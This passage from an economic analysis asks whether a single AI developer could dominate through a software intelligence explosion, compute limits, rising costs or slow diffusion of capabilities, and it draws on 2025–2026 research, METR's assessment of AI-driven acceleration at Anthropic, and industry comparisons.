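| 18 | 3 weeks | 4.7 |
| 19 | 11 days | 11 |

The first ratio is slightly below 1.4 because the doublings before the start took longer than six months. No real process could follow this series to its end, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into about 20 months. The ratio rises even though the follower goes through the same stages at the same speed as the leader, only later.

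Kokotajlo's correction works in the opposite direction. If shared progress cuts the lead from three months to half a month while the doubling time falls from six months to one, the leader's capability advantage is still a factor of 1.4. This advantage grows only if the doubling time shrinks by a larger factor than the lead in calendar time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index respond to effective compute. The estimate implies that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a three-month lead is 3.5 points, which corresponds to about 1.7 times as much effective compute. If the pace doubled and the lead stayed at three months, the lead would be 7 points, or about 2.9 times as much effective compute. Nobody has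 a good estimate of how much more effective compute one developer would need to dominate the others.

### The software intelligence explosion

Growth could become faster than exponential if AI took over improving AI. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems doing research find better algorithms. These let the developer run more or smarter AI systems on its existing chips, and those systems find still better algorithms.

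Diminishing returns might stop this, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists therefore ask how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort, meaning all the research on the problem so far, doubles. They usually call this number r. If r is 2, doubling that research makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research workforce. To achieve the next doubling, the workforce has to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes

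2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is 1, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra workers. Doublings that start at six months stay at six months, and growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, they take 6, 12 and then 24 months, and the process fizzles out. If r is 2, they take 6, 4.2 and then 3 months, which is the series in the table above.

So whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on whether r is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from past software progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software efficiency, but give only a roughly even chance that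 the feedback would make progress accelerate.

That caution seems right, because the data are poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates ranged from below 1 to above 1, with much of the probability above 1, but they had only very imperfect measures of research effort and progress.

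The answer can easily change depending on which of the figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues one uses. On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple each year, r is 1. One estimate they cite has efficiency rising tenfold a year once it includes everything developers do to improve a model. If effort still triples, that would make r about 2.1. Another estimate has efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training large models, which would make r about 0.8.

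If an explosion did begin, it might run for some time before reaching a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that language models use very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the ultimate limit lies far beyond the brain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that software improvements alone have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. At those speeds, a three-month lead would equal more than nine months of progress at the earlier pace in the first case, and more than 30 months in the second.

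The acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them take almost no compute but can't improve the other, overall efficiency only doubles. Code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can also improve by at most a factor of two. A spurt like this would widen the leader's advantage for a while, but followers would narrow it once the leader reached the ceiling and they still had room to improve. One developer could still dominate if it did something irreversible before the others caught up.

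Better software can speed up AI research in two ways. It can let the same chips run more AI researchers, or it can let AI do kinds of research that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these separately and treats research tasks as complements, meaning that doing more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. In such a model, a developer with a million AI programmers may still have to wait for a few people to choose the next project. Adding more AI programmers helps less and less until AI can choose projects too.

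### Whether scarce compute would stop it

Even an excellent AI researcher has to test ideas, and large experiments need many chips. If the number of chips is fixed, experiments may limit the speed of research no matter how many researchers there are.

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends largely on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Researchers can largely make up for scarce compute when σ is above 1, perhaps by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones, but not when it is below 1. Suppose that compute and researchers count equally at the start, compute stays fixed and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold. With σ at 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold. With σ at 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it.

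In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest they could readily replace one with the other. The first version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

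The second version assumes that researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the best existing models. As models grow, each such experiment gets more expensive, even though each unit of compute gets cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments. An explosion would then require research to become easier as algorithms improved, even with a constant number of human researchers, and Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

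They do not claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct data on how much compute went to experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of what went to training. An error in that fraction would affect the estimate of σ only if the error varied. Cunningham and colleagues cite spending data suggesting a very different split, with about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

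Eth and Davidson reply to the argument from scarce compute in a summary of their paper, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI progress could keep accelerating on the same chips because each experiment would need less compute. This reply works well if an experiment of fixed size remains informative, but it fails in Whitfill and Wu's second version. There, a better algorithm makes the experiments and the best models more powerful in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run doesn't change. As far as I can see, the disagreement is about how well small experiments predict results in large models, which the companies probably know much better than anyone outside.

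There is also some evidence that new algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in language models has mostly benefited large-scale training. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the developer gets more compute.

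Tight limits on compute would tend to keep developers with similar amounts of it close together. The leader's better AI would add little to its speed, so a follower with as many chips could move nearly as fast. New generations of chips also reach the large buyers at roughly the same time, so they would act like the wind in Kokotajlo's example.

### How much AI contributes to AI research in 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which reports that by May the company's Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company admits that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff,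 the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model let people produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The gains are largest where someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, Claude agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized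 models.

Choosing what to do next has been harder for AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. The increase shows that the models are improving, but not that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had been poor.

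None of these measures directly shows how much faster the models are improving. METR studied that question between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone added roughly 80 per cent to the earlier pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change.

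The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the tests put the figure between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

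Cunningham and colleagues calculated what it would take for the acceleration to feed itself, rather than just double the pace once, while people still do part of the research. Assuming that r is 1, and using the relation between index scores and effective compute described above, they found that research productivity would have to rise by at least 15 per cent for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then spread Anthropic's fourfold survey estimate over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The result is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold.

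The true return is probably lower still, since fourfold is likely an overestimate and writing code is only part of research. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If r were 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent return. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest models' contribution.

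Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress to be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in a recent filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

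Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues give reason to doubt that it was compounding by itself in mid-2026, but they do not rule out that it soon could. Expectations may need to change quickly, as a forecasting exercise that Cunningham and colleagues also cite shows. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent.

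### Which conditions favour one developer

One developer is most likely to pull away if it speeds up and its rivals don't. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and doubles its pace while the follower's pace stays the same. A year later, the follower will need 15 months to reach the leader's current position. If both double their pace at the same moment, the lead halves to about six weeks, because the follower now covers the same ground twice as fast. The lead stays at three months only if the follower speeds up three months after the leader, when it reaches the same stage.

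The evidence so far suggests that rivals are speeding up too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents speeding up the company's research, and Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of research compute going to such agents grew a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, OpenAI matched its score in about a week, though this comparison covers only released models.

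Secrecy, by contrast, is easy to observe. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend running AI for their own research. Secrecy weakens the shared boost to research that Kokotajlo thought would shrink leads, but it does not remove it. Developers still sell access to most of their strong models, so other people's research benefits from those models even when the methods stay private.

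Strong returns to research would help the leader because a lead of a fixed number of months would become a larger and larger gap in capability. Estimates of these returns (r) lie on both sides of 1, and the best available calculation puts AI's present contribution below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If returns rise and then reach a limit, the leader's advantage would be only temporary.

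It is harder to judge whether compute limits are weak. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is the best direct evidence, but Anthropic's supply of chips is growing very fast, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the supply stopped growing. If the supply of chips turns out to limit the pace of research, an early lead in software will matter less than the ability to buy more chips.

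## Whether rising costs leave fewer developers

The cost of developing frontier AI, including chips, has risen faster than most companies' budgets. This could reduce the number of developers even if no AI takes off and no government intervenes. Economists have studied other industries in which rising costs drove out most competitors, and some of their results apply to AI.

### What it costs to compete

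*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. That roughly agrees with its other estimates, that training compute grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar spent on chips grows 49 per cent a year, which together imply that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 / 1.49).

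The most expensive training runs in Epoch's database suggest slower growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. It roughly doubled each year, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have multiplied it by about 65. The database covers only some models, and developers now disclose little about their largest runs, so it may well be missing the most expensive ones.

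The final training run is a small part of a developer's costs. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, when its revenue was $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and The Paypers reports that the company expects to spend about $122 billion on compute for research alone by 2028.

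A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI spreads this over the working life of the buildings and servers, adds running costs, and estimates a total of $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the servers last only three years. Construction takes about two years, so a developer must commit the money long before it knows what its future models will earn.

Anthropic's finances show how large this gamble has become. The company has applied to sell shares to the public, and its amended filing lists $900.9 billion of obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But Kahn (2026) points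 out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave whenever they like.

### How many companies could pay

The table gives rough counts of the companies that could have sustained each level of spending in late 2026. The counts are judgements based on revenue, fundraising and investment, and include companies that could pay but might choose not to.

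| Spending per year | Comparison | Companies that could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | One or two very large training runs | More than a dozen, including several Chinese companies and well-funded start-ups |
| $10 billion | A one-gigawatt data centre | About ten |
| $50 billion | OpenAI's planned compute spending in 2026 | Six or seven: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps SpaceX |
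| $120 billion | OpenAI's projected research compute in 2028 | Four to six, with most of their investment going to frontier AI |
| $500 billion | Half of the world's AI investment in 2026 | None alone |

The world's total spending also limits the number of developers. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is enough for at most 20 developers spending $50 billion each, 8 spending $120 billion, or 2 spending $500 billion. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, while investment by the large cloud companies has grown by about 70 per cent a year. If both trends continued, the maximum number of developers that could keep pace with OpenAI would fall from 20 to about 11 after one year and 6 after two.

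The squeeze should ease once the leading developers use most of the compute supply, because they could then grow only as fast as the supply does. Epoch AI estimates that for them to keep quadrupling their compute every year after that, total investment would have to more than double each year. The cloud companies are already near their limits, as their investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

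A developer doesn't need to have all this cash, because other companies can borrow it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that finances computing capacity Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, will cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt with this protection carries 5.75 per cent interest, and the part without it carries 8.5 per cent. On $24 billion of debt, the difference would be $660 million a year.

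Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. This is convincing for Anthropic, but less so for a newcomer. Google gives similar support to the companies building Anthropic's data centres, even though its own models compete with Anthropic's. The number of developers who can afford to build frontier models therefore depends partly on which ones a few suppliers are willing to guarantee.

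### Why a bigger market may not make room for more developers

AI revenue is growing very fast, but revenue growth in a market often doesn't increase the number of companies that can afford to compete at the frontier. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

A sunk cost is money a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. In some industries, technology sets this cost, and a larger market has room for more firms. In others, companies choose how much to spend on research or advertising that makes buyers prefer their product. As the market grows, winning customers from rivals brings in more revenue, so every firm spends more. The extra spending uses up revenue that might have supported newcomers. Sutton called these costs endogenous because competition determines them.

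A simple version of the model has N identical firms in a market with total sales of S, each earning S/N² before it pays its fixed cost F. If technology determines F, firms enter until the last one just breaks even:

N = √(S/F)

With a fixed cost of $7.2 billion, sales of $100 billion support 3.7 firms and sales of $1 trillion support 11.8.

Now suppose that firms choose their quality, and that each 1 per cent improvement raises the fixed cost by γ per cent. If no firm would gain by changing its quality and all just break even, then

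N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

The number of firms no longer depends on the size of the market. If γ is 4, a product that is 10 per cent better costs about 46 per cent more to develop, and the market supports 3.7 firms. Each spends $7.2 billion when sales are $100 billion, and $72 billion when they are $1 trillion. If γ is 10, the market supports 6.9 firms. More firms survive when quality costs more to improve, because outspending the others gives a firm less of a lead.

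Sutton's general result sets only a lower limit on how concentrated an industry can be. He tested it on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated in industries with standard products and little advertising, such as sugar. But concentration stayed high even in the largest countries when firms advertised heavily.

AI meets most of the conditions. Buyers respond to quality. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, according to payment data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth that summer partly to stronger competing models. One general model can also serve programmers, lawyers and doctors, so the same research spending attracts customers across the whole market. In a later book, Sutton showed that industries with heavy research spending can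 still have many firms if they consist of separate markets that need different technologies. AI seems to be moving away from separate markets, though politics may keep the American and Chinese ones apart.

Other conditions hold less well. Quality has to come mainly from fixed spending, but developers can also improve an answer by using more computing power each time a customer asks. That raises the cost of each sale and does not produce the same escalation. Some of the spending is also not sunk, because chips keep much of their value to other developers. xAI, for example, is renting a whole data centre and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Some buyers will also settle for less than the best. Axios quotes a chief executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the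 cost of any given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

On balance, Sutton's theory is a good reason not to expect the number of frontier developers to rise with revenue. We can't use it to tell whether the limit is three or seven, because nobody has measured γ for AI. Present spending also looks too high to last without much larger sales. With γ at 4, firms would spend about 27 per cent of their sales on quality, but OpenAI's research spending in 2025 was almost 150 per cent of its revenue. Investors are counting on a future market that may not be large enough to support every developer they have funded.

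### Forces within the market for models

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among AI developers in October 2024, according to *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of their working paper. Fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and prices were so low that some observers thought the leaders barely covered their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra still saw a real risk that one or a few companies would come to dominate the market.

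They point first to economies of scale and scope. Training is a large fixed cost, serving another customer costs relatively little, and one model has many uses, so the developer with the most customers pays the least for training per sale. A lead might also grow because better models attract users whose data help improve the next model. The evidence for this feedback is weak so far. xAI had no users when it started in 2023, yet came within a point of first place on Epoch AI's index two years later.

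Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company with its own models could deny computing power to a competing developer. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj consider control of such inputs the main threat. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep competitors out for long, but expect the owners of computing power and private data to confine most newcomers to building applications on other companies' models. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) adds that the largest technology companies control many of the channels through which AI products reach customers.

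So far, the suppliers have found it more profitable to serve their competitors than to exclude them. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and helps to guarantee its data centres. This relationship could change if Google came to see the next model as decisive. Anthropic is reducing its dependence by planning its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) sees meaningful concentration in both infrastructure and models, but regards the model market's future as very uncertain, because cheap models that are good enough might take much of the demand.

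Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect the frontier to stay competitive. At least three companies make similar models, hundreds of benchmarks let customers compare them, and software that routes requests between providers makes switching easy. When companies sell nearly identical products, they undercut each other to win customers until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that at a 5 per cent profit margin, recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year.

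This is strong evidence against any company locking in its customers today, but weak evidence that many developers will survive. A developer that charges only the cost of producing one more unit has nothing left to pay for training. In Sutton's theory, tougher price competition leads to *fewer* firms, because each needs a larger share of the market to recover its fixed costs. In the extreme case, where products are identical and switching is free, only one developer could cover its training costs.

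Narayanan and Kapur think the developers will protect themselves by selling products that are harder to replace, such as AI agents that learn how a customer's whole organisation works. This could keep several developers in business, since each would have customers who found it hard to switch. It would also be harder for a newcomer with an equally good model to enter the market.

### Car makers and chip makers

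The number of companies has fallen steeply in other industries while sales grew. The counts of American car makers come from the historian James Flink for the years up to 1929 and from the economist Steven Klepper for 1941. The chip figures are approximate industry counts of the companies that could make the most advanced generation of chips.

| Year | American car makers | Year | Makers of leading-edge chips |
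|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 30 | 2002 | about 26 |
| 1908 | 253 | 2006 | about 14 |
| 1920 | 108 | 2015 | about 5 |
| 1929 | 44 | 2018 | 3 |
| 1941 | 9 | 2026 | 3 |

American car production rose about 70-fold between 1908 and 1929, while more than four-fifths of the makers disappeared. Early companies could enter the industry cheaply by assembling cars from parts they bought. Ford then introduced the moving assembly line and cut the price of the Model T from $850 to under $300. In the 1920s steel bodies and yearly model changes required expensive machinery that only large producers could use at full capacity. By 1929 Ford, General Motors and Chrysler made about 80 per cent of the cars, and the Depression put most of the others out of business.

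Unlike the early car industry, frontier AI never had hundreds of developers, so a similar percentage fall would start from a much smaller number. Ford won largely by making cars more cheaply, whereas AI developers have competed mainly on what their models can do. A car maker also needed years to build the factories and dealerships to serve the whole country, while a developer with enough chips can offer a new model worldwide within a day.

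Chip making resembles AI more closely, because each generation of chips requires more research and a more expensive factory. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the next generation in 2018, leaving Samsung, Intel and the Taiwanese company TSMC to continue. Many of the companies that gave up manufacturing stayed in business by designing chips for TSMC to make. AI developers could do something similar by building products on a competitor's model or an open-weight one. They would still have customers, but they would not independently control frontier AI.

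The comparison with chip makers fails in that their skill lies largely in running their own factories and is hard for rivals to copy, whereas methods for training AI have spread much faster. A chip factory also has few other uses, while a developer that falls behind can rent its data centre to another. Governments have subsidised Intel and the Japanese newcomer Rapidus, which has kept the number of chip makers higher than the market might have, and they could do the same for AI developers.

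### Mergers, exits and new entrants in 2025 and 2026

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. xAI was no longer an independent company, but the number of frontier developers did not fall, because its staff went on training models and Elon Musk already led both companies. The merger also gave xAI access to more capital. SpaceX hoped to raise more than $75 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026). But the merged company also rents computing power to Anthropic, which helps a competitor and lets the company earn money from that competitor's success.

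Developers can also disappear without a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had trained models close to the frontier, and Amazon did much the same with Adept. Both start-ups survived in name, so a count of company closures would not have included them.

Funding is concentrating faster than the number of developers is falling. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, and Anthropic has raised $141 billion in all. New companies can still raise sums that would have been enormous a few years ago. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both founded by former OpenAI leaders, each raised about $2 billion in one round in 2025. But at Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute, $2 billion would last about 18 days. Such rounds show that investors will pay for a chance at a new idea, but they give little indication of whether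 a newcomer can match the leaders' scale.

None of the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 had left the field by November 2026, and Meta and Google had both improved their positions after falling behind. The Chinese companies give further reason to doubt that spending alone determines who stays close to the leaders. The six leading Chinese companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, yet Moonshot's best model came within three points of the top model on one index in July. Moonshot may have achieved this partly by learning from the leaders, in which case it could stay close to them without being able to overtake them.

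### Whether a shakeout would finish in time

Past industry shakeouts took decades. The number of American car makers fell by about 8 per cent a year between 1908 and 1929, and the number of leading chip makers fell by about 13 per cent a year between 2002 and 2018. At those rates, five frontier developers would fall to three or four in four years. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading project's programmers was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's median for the time from there to superintelligence was two years. If lock-in became possible around 2030, a shakeout at the historical pace would still be under way.

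The number of AI developers might fall quickly. The leading chip makers lost about a quarter of their number with each new generation of chips. If each new generation of AI models had the same effect and one arrived every year, five developers would fall to about two in three years. A developer could also quickly win its rivals' customers if its AI sped up its research more than theirs did.

But whether developers drop out depends on funding as well as technology, and current funding could keep weak developers going for years. Anthropic's reported cash would cover almost two years of its near-term commitments even if its revenue stopped. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses. Investors who believe superintelligence is close also have a reason to keep funding a company in third or fourth place, since the prize would be far larger than any ordinary profit.

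A financial crash is the most likely cause of a sudden drop in the number of developers before 2030. Developers depend on many of the same lenders, chip suppliers and cloud companies, so a loss of confidence could hit several developers at once. The strongest survivor might then rent the failed companies' chips and hire their researchers within months, and its lead could grow just as AI becomes able to speed up research.

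Without a crash, rising costs seem more likely to leave three to six frontier developers around 2030 than only one. If lock-in became possible a decade or more later, a shakeout would have had time to finish. But the chip industry's shakeout left three companies at the frontier, and that number hasn't changed since 2018. Costs could reduce AI to a similar number of developers, and one of them would still need some other advantage to become the only one left.

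## Whether followers can copy the leaders

Frontier research may become too expensive for all but a few developers, but a company that copies the results avoids much of the cost. If copying is quick, many developers could gain the ability to make an outcome permanent soon after the first one does. The leader would then be the only developer with that ability for just a short time.

### How capability spreads

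Followers can learn what worked from published research, but they still have to write the code, collect the data and pay for the training. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

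Secrecy is the main obstacle to this route. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies.

Employees who switch companies bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. They can explain an idea in their first week, but the new employer may need another three months to train a model that uses it, while the leader keeps improving. Some researchers left OpenAI for Mistral, but the richest developers also hire from poorer ones and from universities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost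 of living.

Followers can copy skills from a leader's finished model through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training their own model on its answers. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

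Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, though the evidence is patchy. Small copies are much weaker than the original. R1 solves 97 per cent of a standard mathematics test and correctly answers 72 per cent of graduate-level science questions in another. A version with about 4 per cent as many active parameters still solves 84 per cent of the mathematics problems, but correctly answers only 34 per cent of the science questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Followers probably also need to train their models by trial and error, which takes compute and suitable practice tasks. A leader can obstruct distillation by closing suspicious accounts, hiding its model's intermediate reasoning, as OpenAI does, or refusing to sell its best model.

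When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the finished model the same day. They can modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can never withdraw it. They don't necessarily get the training data or the methods, so they may be unable to build its successor. Hardware is also an obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after three days because it had run out of computing capacity.

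This route depends on developers' willingness to give their models away, and they often change their minds. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, and Meta has since moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1.

A follower could get even an unreleased model by stealing it. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 26 days and the developer would have a better chance of noticing it. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and researchers to improve it so that it didn't soon go out of date.

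### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

A follower can also simply wait until training gets cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues describe the process with a formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms.

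These improvements have two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets move further ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for methods that need less training data.

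Suppose three developers can each spend $900 million on a training run, six can spend $300 million and twenty can spend $100 million. Suppose also that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year and budgets stay the same.

| Year | Cost of the first year's best model | Developers able to build it | Effective compute behind the newest model | Developers able to build the newest model |
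|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | $300 million | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | $100 million | 29 | 9 | 3 |

After one year, nine developers can build the original model, up from three. Only the same three can build the new best model, and the other six are always one year behind.

That lag depends on budgets, and would stay at one year if every developer's budget tripled each year. If only the three leaders' budgets tripled, the second group would need two years to match the leaders' year-1 model and three years to match their year-2 model. Pilz and colleagues expected the leaders to gain in this way because the leaders' spending had been growing faster than everyone else's. Leaders also keep some of their better algorithms secret, and some design their own chips.

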